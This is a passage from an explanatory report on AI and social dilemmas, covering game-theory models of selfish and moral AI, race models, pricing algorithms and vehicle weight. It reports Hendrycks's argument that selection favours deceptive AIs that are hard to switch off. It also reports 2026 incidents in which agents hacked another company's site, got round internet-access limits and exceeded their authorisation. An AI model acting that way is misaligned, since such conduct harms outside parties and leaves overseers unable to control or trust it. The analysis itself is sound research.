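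When people can choose among all four designs, selfish AI replaces the rest. It adds almost nothing to average wealth, so its users gain mainly by taking from people who have no AI. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, rises from 0.17 to 0.88.

The 46 per cent without AI lack it because early adopters have made them too poor to buy it, not because they rejected it. Their average wealth is −104, and the price is 37. When only the selfish design is on sale, adoption stops sooner, at 25 per cent, because there are no milder designs to help some people become rich enough to buy. A higher price also reduces adoption and widens the gap.

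If everyone used utilitarian AI, average wealth would be 378, two and a half times the level without AI, and inequality would be lower than in any other case. But people who choose freely never all end up using it. When a utilitarian AI meets a person without one, the person chooses for themselves and the AI then does what is best for the two of them together, often at its owner's expense. Its owner sees that people without AI are richer and drops it. Fernandes and colleagues say that even in an all-utilitarian world, everyone could give up their AI if one person without AI appeared.

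Not everyone would gain from solving this apparent social dilemma. A selfish adopter has 510 in the 25 per cent case and would lose 132 in an all-utilitarian world, but in the 54 per cent case they have 370 and would gain 8. When few people own selfish AI, those owners therefore have good reason to oppose a switch that would help everyone else. That reason weakens as ownership spreads.

The human-conscious design is the only one that both persists under free choice and leaves both groups better off, with 168 for adopters and 172 for everyone else. Its share settles at about 40 per cent, because its users do better than other people below that level and worse above it. But it achieves only about a tenth of the improvement that universal utilitarian AI would bring, and it survives only if the selfish design is unavailable. Fernandes, Santos and Lopes conclude that keeping it in use would require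 regulation.

When AI is free, everyone has one after about 2,500 steps, and average wealth is back to 150. An AI that wins by outwitting people without one has no advantage once everyone has one. Selfish AI still spreads to about 89 per cent of the population, because people occasionally drop their AI at random and selfish systems exploit them best. Inequality is slightly lower than in the world without AI. This is the dilemma in its purest form, because people end up with 150 on average when they could all have had 378.

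Equal access does not guarantee equal benefits either. In a separate calculation, Fernandes and colleagues consider two groups whose members cooperate among themselves and take advantage of the other group. Everyone gets the same AI, which prevents the same fraction of each person's mistakes. If one group makes up three quarters of the population, each of its members gains two thirds more from the AI than each member of the minority. A user-aligned system helps prejudiced users act on their prejudice more reliably, just as it helps them carry out their other wishes.

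### How much depends on the rules

These results depend on people caring only about their own wealth. But in the collective-risk game, most people set up programs that contributed their share. Fernandes and colleagues leave such altruistic choices for later work.

The people in the simulation also cannot respond to one another's AI. They don't build reputations or turn anyone away, and a person without AI behaves the same towards a utilitarian system as towards a selfish one. Users of utilitarian AI therefore get nothing in return for its restraint. Fernandes, Santos and Lopes suggest that groups of these users might survive if people mostly dealt with a small circle of others or avoided those with a bad reputation.

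The strength of imitation may matter too. With *β* at 0.1 and differences in wealth of several hundred points, people almost always copy the rich. Han and colleagues note that in similar models a few artificial agents that always cooperate can keep a whole population cooperating, though this depends on how strongly success drives imitation. Someone with only a rough idea of how well other people are served by their assistants may be much slower to switch.

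The games are close to a worst case for considerate AI because the players mostly divide money that already exists. The same may be true of booking a table or arguing over a refund. Two people who use AI to plan a joint project have much more to gain together, so an owner would lose less by using an AI that looks for the largest total. How people pay for AI could also change the outcome. Fernandes, Santos and Lopes say more people could afford AI if they paid for each use instead of all at once.

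### Do constraints lose because they remove options?

In the simulation, the selfish design wins because it may take any action that pays. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development in general will tend to reward this freedom. He starts from three conditions that are enough for natural selection to operate on anything, whether or not it is alive:

- Individuals vary.
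- Later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Developers make many different systems, build new ones from old ones or copy their rivals, and sell more of some than of others. Web browsers developed in the same way. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for better products, and Microsoft eventually built its replacement on the technology behind Google's Chrome.

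Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can obey the law when that pays, and break it when breaking it pays better and nobody will notice. It should therefore do at least as well as the first agent in every situation and better in a few. Rivals then copy it. If some developers build considerate systems anyway, he expects less considerate ones to outcompete them.

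By "selfish" he means systems that are self-serving, deceive even their own users, and become hard to switch off. He expects the most successful systems to be like this, because systems with these traits last longer. He argues that AI systems might still cooperate with each other when the cooperation is returned, but that this would not protect people once they had little to offer in exchange.

His main historical evidence is that developers moved from rule-based programs, which people could inspect, to deep learning, which performs better but is much harder to understand. This shows that developers accepted a loss of safety for better performance, but not that the systems they chose were less considerate of third parties.

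The argument is informal. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a blog post, objects that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models and that a conclusion this extreme needs one. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection produces ruthless creatures when it is blind, but that people choose which AI systems to develop, approve and buy, which is more like breeding dogs. Breeders have made many dogs obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Competition can favor safety in a similar way, as when airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights. Boudry and Friederich do agree that AI systems that copied themselves without human control would be dangerous.

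Boudry and Friederich's reply is more reassuring about systems that turn on their users than about systems that serve their users at other people's expense. Breeding gives breeders what they want, and Boudry and Friederich note that some wanted fighting dogs. Airline passengers will pay for safety because they are on the plane. But the diners who lose out to Assistant A are not its customers, so its customers' choices don't protect them.

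### When a constraint is worth having

Having more options can't hurt someone acting alone, but it can when other people see those options and respond to them. People often give up options on purpose, for example by signing a contract with penalties or putting money in escrow, so that others will trust them. Ao and Wu (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. In their model, everyone chooses between a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which can also defect by taking advantage of the other side. Both are free, and people can see each other's AI before they act.

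Strangers meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what a person earns in the example that Ao and Wu use.

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
| **Defect** | *T* = 5 | *P* = 1 |

Defecting always earns more, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. The model requires only that *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

Selfish people care only about these earnings. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth *b* = 3 when both sides cooperate, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by exploiting the other side. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

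Suppose there is no AI and a conditional cooperator thinks a stranger will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating is worth 6*q* to her, and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*). Cooperating is at least as good when *q* is at least one half. Selfish people always defect, so conditional cooperators must make up at least half the population before they can expect enough cooperation. In general, the required share is

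(*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*).

If only 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and earns a payoff of 1, though any two conditional cooperators would cooperate if they could recognise each other.

The moral AI solves this problem. Let *x* be the share of conditional cooperators, and suppose one of them is the first to adopt it. With probability *x* she meets another conditional cooperator, who sees that her AI cannot defect and therefore cooperates. She gets 6 instead of 1. With probability 1 − *x* she meets a selfish person, who exploits her, and she gets 0 instead of 1. Adopting is worthwhile if 5*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, which means if *x* is greater than 1/6. The general formula for this cutoff is

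(*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *S*).

Cooperation can now begin when a sixth of the population is willing, rather than half. In this setting, having an unconstrained AI that can defect hurts a conditional cooperator, because strangers who know she could defect will defect first.

Some conditional cooperators still keep the unconstrained AI. They can cooperate when they meet a moral AI and protect themselves when they don't, so they benefit from other people's commitment without making one. At *x* = 40 per cent, 70 per cent of conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. Selfish people never do, since they earn 5 by exploiting its users.

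### How success ends demand

Ao and Wu then let the population change. They assume that whichever type of person earns more money becomes more common over time, and that satisfaction does not count towards this. With their formulas and the payoffs above, the average earnings are:

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them with moral AI | Selfish people earn | Conditional cooperators earn |
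|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 2.12 | 1.31 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the moral AI raises both types' earnings above the 1 they would earn without AI. But it helps selfish people most, because they now meet so many people who cannot defect. Selfish people become more common, which makes the moral AI riskier to use, so fewer of the remaining conditional cooperators adopt it. As the conditional cooperators' share falls toward one sixth, demand for the moral AI disappears and everyone defects again.

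Without the moral AI, everyone would have kept earning 1, so neither type would have had an advantage and conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 per cent. The moral AI makes people cooperate for a while, but afterwards fewer people want to cooperate. This happens whenever conditional cooperators start out between a sixth and a half of the population.

Hendrycks also expects constrained AI to lose, but he argues that a constraint is a disadvantage from the start, so a constrained system should struggle to find buyers. In Ao and Wu's model, people want the moral AI because of its constraint, and it fails only after its success has enriched the people who exploit it. Strong early sales would therefore count against Hendrycks's explanation, but they would not show that moral AI could last.

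### Hidden constraints, leaky constraints and the right to refuse

People have no reason to trust a constraint they can't see. In Ao and Wu's model, each person sees the other's AI with probability *ρ*. In the example, this raises the adoption cutoff from 1/6 to 1/(6*ρ*), as long as *ρ* is above one third. If people see each other's AI half the time, demand ends once conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population. Poor visibility makes the moral AI less useful, but it leaves more conditional cooperators at the end, because demand ends before selfish people have gained as much.

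Some AI agents can already identify themselves to one another. Under the Agent2Agent Protocol, an agent provides a card that lists its provider, version and capabilities. But the card does not certify how the agent will behave, which a stranger would need to know to trust the agent.

The constraint might also fail with a small probability *ε* that everyone knows, leaving the user free to defect when it does. This makes the moral AI more attractive, because other people still see it and mostly trust it, while its user can sometimes avoid exploitation or even exploit someone else. If it fails one time in five, the cutoff falls from a sixth to a seventh, so people keep using it for longer and conditional cooperators become even rarer. This result holds only for small failure rates (below one in three in the example), and an AI that could always defect would be no different from the unconstrained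 one.

The most hopeful change is to let people refuse to deal with each other, as a restaurant does when it turns away a reseller's bot. If either side refuses, each gets an amount between *S* and *R*. One stable outcome is that everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise nobody will deal with them. Everyone earns 3, and neither type gains on the other.

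Another outcome is also stable. Suppose refusal leaves both sides with 0.5 and only 10 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. The conditional cooperators might all adopt the moral AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and deal with each other. The conditional cooperators then earn 0.75 on average and the selfish people 0.95, because the conditional cooperators refuse nine meetings out of ten. The conditional cooperators' share would keep falling even though it is already below the original cutoff. The right to refuse works best when refusal is already so common that selfish people have to adopt the moral AI. Even then it only stops the decline. Ao and Wu find no stable outcome in which conditional cooperators earn more than selfish people.

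### What could test the models

Each result depends on assumptions that researchers could check:

| Assumption | If it is false | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the AI that makes its users richest (Fernandes and colleagues) | Considerate designs keep some users | Let people choose among the four designs for real money, and show them what others earn |
| AI users gain mainly at the expense of people without AI (Fernandes and colleagues) | Non-users can still afford AI later | Compare the prices non-users pay before and after AI delegates become common in a market |
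| Having more options earns more (Hendrycks) | Constrained systems can compete | Sell the same model with strict and loose rules, and compare what its users earn |
| People see and believe the constraint (Ao and Wu) | Demand for moral AI ends sooner | Randomly decide whether participants see each other's type of AI |
| Conditional cooperators cooperate with AI (Ao and Wu) | Nobody adopts moral AI | Measure how the same people treat human and AI partners |
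| Types of people that earn more become more common (Ao and Wu) | Demand for moral AI can last | Follow people's willingness to cooperate, and their earnings, over many years |

Han and colleagues recommend experiments in mixed groups of people and AI agents that vary the share of AI agents, how transparent they are, and whether they coordinate with one another. Such experiments could test most of the assumptions in the table within a few months.

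People have been keen to exploit artificial agents in experiments, so the assumption that conditional cooperators will cooperate with an AI looks doubtful. In Ao and Wu's example, a conditional cooperator cooperates with a moral AI only if the satisfaction she gets from it is worth more than 2, the difference between *T* and *R*. If cooperating with another person's AI gives her less satisfaction than that, she will exploit it like anyone else. The moral AI's users would then earn nothing from anyone who kept the unconstrained AI, so demand for the moral AI would never begin.

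Both models leave out people who are affected but take no part, such as the diner who finds the restaurant full. Everyone who loses in these games could have adopted an AI too. The models also leave out developers and governments, though other models cover races between developers and penalties for unsafe systems.

The assumption that people's preferences follow earnings is the hardest to test, because no short experiment can show it. Han and colleagues list the link between short experiments and long-run change as an open problem. The assumption may hold for companies, since a firm that earns more can expand and one that others keep exploiting may close. People's willingness to cooperate probably changes much more slowly than AI products, which developers replace within months. If conditional cooperators stayed at 40 per cent of the population, the moral AI would keep 28 per cent of all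 users indefinitely.

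## Why do firms that call for safety still buy and build riskier systems?

These models fit firms better than they fit private users. Many firms also say publicly that AI should be safe and responsible, so their statements can be compared with what they buy and build.

### What companies promise and what they check

Most firms buy AI rather than build it. The accounting firm EY's *Responsible AI Pulse* survey (2025) covered 975 senior executives at large companies. Seventy-two per cent said AI was already part of most or all of their company's initiatives, but only about a third reported having the controls that EY considers necessary for responsible use. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) found that 63 per cent of the organisations it studied, all of which had recently suffered a breach, had no finished policy for governing AI. EY and IBM both sell help with such problems, so they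 have an interest in finding them.

Companies that do have rules on AI use cannot count on their staff to follow them. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, for example by putting confidential information into a free public chatbot. About two thirds had relied on an AI's output without checking it.

All these figures are self-reports, and most concern risks to the company itself. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot finishes work sooner, while the employer bears most of the damage if the contract leaks. The company may have been sincere about its policy, but it failed to control its staff, which is a different problem from free riding on the public. None of these surveys measured whether a company would give up profit to protect people outside it.

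### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

Pricing software at German petrol stations has measurably made money for its adopters at other people's expense. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel on their phones. The same data let a station's software track rivals' prices continuously. Pricing software that learns from its own results became widely available in Germany around 2017.

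Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins, the difference between a station's retail price and the wholesale price. They had no list of which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as more price changes a day or faster reactions to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such shifts occurred within four weeks. Because a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons, they predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted.

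Clark and Ershov (2023) report that margins rose by about 15 per cent on average after adoption. Where only two or three stations competed and all of them adopted, margins were almost 40 per cent higher than where none did. If only some adopted, margins did not rise. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimated that prices rose by 4 cents a litre in two-station markets where both had adopted, which adds €2 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank.

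Stations with no local competitor did not gain significantly from the software, so better forecasting of demand cannot explain much of the increase. The software seems to have weakened competition instead. Where two competing stations both used it, each became more likely to respond immediately to the other's price cut with its own. A station that cuts its price by 2 cents normally attracts drivers from the station across the road. If that station matches the cut within minutes, few drivers switch, and both stations earn less on every litre. In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software, which would fit an algorithm that needed time to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

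Before they adopted the software, the *stations* faced the social dilemma. Each gained by undercutting the other, but both lost when both did it. The software helped them cooperate, and drivers paid higher prices as a result. A station that adopted it alone gained nothing, whereas the buyer of Assistant A gets a better table no matter what other diners use. AI that cooperates well with other AI can therefore be bad for everyone outside the arrangement.

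Buying this software reveals a preference for higher profit, not for harming drivers. A manager may have wanted only to save time or predict demand. Assad and colleagues know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies. Their estimates also depend on guessing correctly which stations adopted the software. Between the draft and the later version, the share of stations they counted as adopters fell from about 30 to 20 per cent, and the estimated average rise in margins increased from 9 to 15 per cent, though the result for small markets barely changed.

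Similar evidence comes from other markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing by language models, calls the evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices "now substantial" and cites, among others, work on Amazon sellers who use these algorithms.

But people do not always keep using such software. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 participants play competing firms. Both firms in a pair sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper one and would pay at most 4. At a shared price of 4, each firm earned 120 a round. Some participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm that charged 4, responded to a rival's price cut by charging 1 in the next round, and then returned to 4. The participants knew the algorithm could raise profits.

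Between 45 and 86 per cent of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and on whether they could overrule it. But adoption fell over the five games, and by the last one prices were significantly higher among participants who had never been offered an algorithm. People overruled it or undercut rivals who used it, even though undercutting it earned them less. A firm that charged 3 when the algorithm charged 4 earned 180, then 30 in the punishment round, for a total of 210, while keeping to 4 would have earned 240.

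The experiment's results are consistent with the German finding that a few adopters are not enough. They may also explain why petrol stations benefited more from their software, since its developers say that most customers let it run without human intervention. A self-serving system that is profitable only when everyone uses it can fail because people are too competitive to let it run without interfering.

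### A race in which precautions cost time

A company that builds AI faces a different temptation, to cut safety work so that a rival doesn't get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

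A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level and are equally likely to win. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains *dse*/*µ*. It also takes on an extra risk *d* in the one race out of *n* that it would have won anyway, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

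*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more.

With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, half of all races end in disaster, and each team has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both chose full safety, they would still win equally often, and each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. Both teams would therefore sincerely prefer a safe race, but neither would choose full safety alone. With five such teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

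### When rivals can see each other

The race changes when every team knows how capable the others are. The leading team can then afford some precautions, but only as many as its lead allows. Call the lead *Δ*. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety *Δ* below the leader's, so its own AI would work with probability *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as the first amount is no larger than the second, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without inviting a challenge is

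*s* = *Δ*/*e*.

A bitter enemy with a lead of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.9. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses 0.1, and the race ends in disaster nine times out of ten.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. A larger *µ* means skill matters more and skipping precautions matters less.

| Weight of skill (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
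|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a dangerous winner is likely only if every team is weak. If everyone's capability is public, even a strong team takes risks when the runner-up is close behind. As skill becomes more important, close races become a bigger danger than races between weak teams.

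This result concerns knowledge of *capability*, so it doesn't mean that companies should hide their precautions from each other. A company might be more willing to take care if it could check that its rival was doing the same, but the model doesn't include that possibility. Outside inspectors could do the checking, but if they also revealed how close the rival was, they might undo some of the benefit.

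Han and colleagues point out that most models of AI races assume the winner takes nearly everything, whereas several companies may go on selling different AI systems side by side. If second place still pays well, a company loses less by taking its time. The models also leave out users, who might refuse a product they don't trust.

### Playing the race for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and told them to act as rival companies in a race for real money. In each round, each player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

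The unsafe move also earned more in each round. Each player got 1 point if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6. But a winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who are always safe tie with 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the whole prize and finishes with 110.4 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one unsafe move in nine carries a 10 per cent risk of losing those points, so the player can expect about 99, and the other gets 8.6. If both make one unsafe move in the same round, they tie again and can expect 54 each. If both are unsafe throughout, they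 can expect 6.8 each. Players are strongly tempted to take risks because each extra unsafe move can raise their own expected score, but both are worse off once the other matches it.

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, there is no such dilemma, because two players who are always unsafe can expect 61.2 points each, slightly more than two safe players.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the data did not support them. They expected participants to make fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but the shares of unsafe moves were nearly identical, at 56.4 and 55.8 per cent. Participants' general taste for risk, measured in a separate choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe moves either. The small difference between the groups is less surprising given that a single unsafe move in nine rounds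 carries a risk of about 10 per cent in the first group and 7 per cent in the second.

In the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 64 per cent of moves were unsafe. But the researchers added this group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, they found no statistically significant differences between the groups.

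They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to copy an opponent's unsafe move. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high if their opponent had just made one. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe move to about 65 per cent. The type of analysis they had planned beforehand allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

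The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not clearly in another (*p* = 0.113). Both results apply only when both players had just made safe moves. After making an unsafe move, players who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely than those behind to make another. These analyses were exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

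The participants' moves are revealed preferences, though about small sums. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment shows how much of their *own* money people will risk to beat a rival. They might be more careful when strangers could get hurt, or less careful because someone else would bear the loss. A version in which a charity also lost money when an unsafe player won could show which.

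### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race model, in which the leading team's safety depends on the size of its lead.

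When a company makes or withdraws a pledge, it is stating a preference. Halting work already under way is better evidence of what the company values, because it causes delay and costs money. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

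On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped training again, ending that run and pausing other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

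OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

These decisions suggest that competition does not always prevent a company from stopping on its own. No rival had agreed to stop with OpenAI. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

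But these dangers also threatened the companies themselves. A model that ignores its limits is a poor product as well as a public hazard, because customers can't trust it with their company's files. An agent that attacks another business exposes its developer to lawsuits and loss of trust. In the terms used for assistants, OpenAI held back a system that was not reliably *user-aligned*. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of whether it would hold back a model that does exactly what paying customers want and harms only strangers, as the petrol stations' software did. The pauses with known lengths were also short, and a company's willingness to wait two weeks doesn't show that it would wait a year.

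Public statements over the same months called for more than any company did alone. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. On 22 September Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

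Like the 100 users, a company can sincerely call for a slower industry while still releasing new models. It can admit evaluators on its own without serious harm to its business, but if it slowed down alone, it could lose customers and investors while its rivals carried on. Altman's promise to match looks like conditional cooperation, but so far it covers only the least burdensome of the proposals.

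On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it does not protect a careful company from rivals that take less care.

### Pressure, disagreement or reputation?

Companies may warn about AI and go on building it because of competitive pressure, but also because they disagree about how dangerous it is. A few days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. On this view, companies don't need to coordinate if each can be trusted to stop when it sees a problem.

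Even without free riding, disagreement about risk can produce a riskier outcome than most companies want, because the most optimistic companies determine how much risk everyone faces. Suppose five companies develop similar models, and all agree that nobody should release one with more than a 5 per cent chance of causing serious harm. Their honest estimates of that chance are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 per cent. The two companies with the lowest estimates release their models, although the average estimate is 6 per cent and the other three companies think the release is wrong.

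Firms may also call for safety mainly for the sake of their reputation. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, note that large technology companies responded to public criticism with many ethical guidelines, most of them vague and non-binding. They share other critics' worry that this is "ethics washing", an appearance of good conduct meant to keep regulators away. A call for the whole industry to slow down can also serve a leading company's interests, because a slowdown would preserve its lead.

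Concern for reputation alone does not explain why a company would pause and delay its own products, unless the damage to its reputation from another incident would hurt it more than the delay. Competitive pressure fits the new wording of Anthropic's policy best, since it explicitly mentions the lead over competitors. But a company that had come to believe the danger was smaller could also use a competitor's lead as a convenient reason to relax its promise.

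Researchers could tell the three explanations apart by watching what changes a company's behaviour. If competitive pressure is the cause, a company should slow down once it can verify that its rivals have done so. If companies disagree about risk, a test result that they all accept should bring their decisions closer together, even if they have made no agreement with each other. If a company speaks mainly for its reputation, it should keep its promises while outsiders are watching and drop them when they become expensive to keep. All three explanations could apply to the same company, because its chief executive, investors and engineers may think differently.

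### Can the engineers refuse?

A company can't build a harmful system if nobody will work on it. Strümke and colleagues describe developers who discover that their hiring software discriminates against minorities and that fixing the bias would make the software perform worse. They tell their managers, who may ignore or threaten to replace them. The example is a composite of what developers have told the researchers at conferences, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

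The developers would rather live in a society with fair hiring software, but a developer who resigns loses a salary, and the company hires someone else. Similarly, a company that takes on the whole burden of ethical development may lose out to competitors. Strümke and colleagues argue that the solution has to start with the developers. If no company could find people willing to do unethical work, none would have to fear a less scrupulous rival. They want a binding professional code like those in medicine, where a doctor can refuse an improper request with the support of the whole profession. They see the code as a supplement to legislation, which is passed too slowly to cover every new system.

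Engineers can stop a risky project by refusing to work on it only if nearly all of them refuse. If a project needs ten engineers and 1,000 people could do the work, 990 can turn it down and the company will still fill every post. Doctors who break their profession's rules can lose their licence to practise, but AI developers need no licence, so a company can hire anyone it chooses.

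## How closely does this resemble other failures to supply a public good?

A company achieves little by refusing risky work that a competitor will do anyway. Drivers, shoppers and social-media users faced similar problems long before companies sold AI assistants, and researchers know more about what these groups actually choose.

### Heavier cars

A heavy car protects the people inside it and endangers the people it hits. Its buyers have paid for it, unlike the respondents in the surveys about self-sacrificing cars, so the purchase is a revealed preference. It doesn't show why they chose the car, since a large vehicle also carries more.

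Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds on one vehicle raises the risk of a death in the vehicle it hits by 40 to 50 per cent. They put the total harm to others at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of 97 cents on every gallon of petrol. An earlier version (2011) used police reports from eight US states and found about one extra fatal outcome in every 900 collisions. Because aggressive drivers might prefer heavy vehicles, Anderson and Auffhammer also looked at collisions between two vehicles of equal weight. If aggressive driving explained the result, crashes between two heavy vehicles should have been deadlier than crashes between two light ones, but they weren't.

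Anderson and Auffhammer describe these purchases as an arms race, and think its main cost is money rather than lives. If every driver buys a car that is 1,000 pounds heavier, total deaths may hardly change, but everyone pays for a bigger car and more fuel. Insurance could in principle make owners pay for the danger they create. But in 2011, when the paper appeared, most US states set the minimum injury coverage at $25,000 or less per person, while the government valued a life at $5.8 million.

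More recent data suggest that the trade-off depends on how heavy the vehicle already is. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits — but substantial dangers* puts the dividing line at the average weight of about 4,000 pounds. Jalopnik's *Massive Pedestrian Crushers Don't Actually Keep Occupants Safe Either, New Research Shows* reports that for lighter cars, an extra 500 pounds was associated with 17 fewer driver deaths per million vehicles a year and one more death in the other vehicle. Carrier Management (2025) reports that for pickups above the average weight, the same increase was associated with one fewer driver death and seven more deaths in the cars they hit.

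On these figures, adding 500 pounds to a light car means 16 fewer deaths in total, so there is no dilemma. Adding the same weight to a heavy pickup means six more deaths, and the buyer is barely any safer. Someone who chooses a very heavy pickup for safety is therefore more likely to be misinformed than free riding. The facts might change their mind, but a buyer who wants the pickup for its size has no selfish reason to reconsider.

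Vehicles have become less dangerous to other people in some respects, even though buyers have kept choosing heavier ones. WardsAuto reports that the average new US vehicle weighed a record 4,371 pounds in 2023, 215 more than in 2019. IIHS's *SUVs no longer pose outsize risk to car occupants* (2019) reports that people in cars were far more likely to die in a collision with an SUV than with another car in the 1990s, but only slightly more likely by 2013–16. Pickups are still more dangerous. Carscoops reports that they were 2.5 times as likely as cars to cause deaths in other cars in 2011–16, and a little under twice as likely in 2017–22. Manufacturers have made vehicles more compatible in crashes since 2009, and cars and SUVs are now closer in weight. Neither change seems to have depended on buyers deciding to protect strangers.

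### Two roads into town

Drivers make one another worse off through the roads they choose, and in a simple case one can calculate the loss exactly. In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, everyone drives from the same suburb to the same city on one of two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes, and the narrow road takes 60*x* minutes, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it.

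The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it and everyone drives for 60 minutes. For any other split, the average time is

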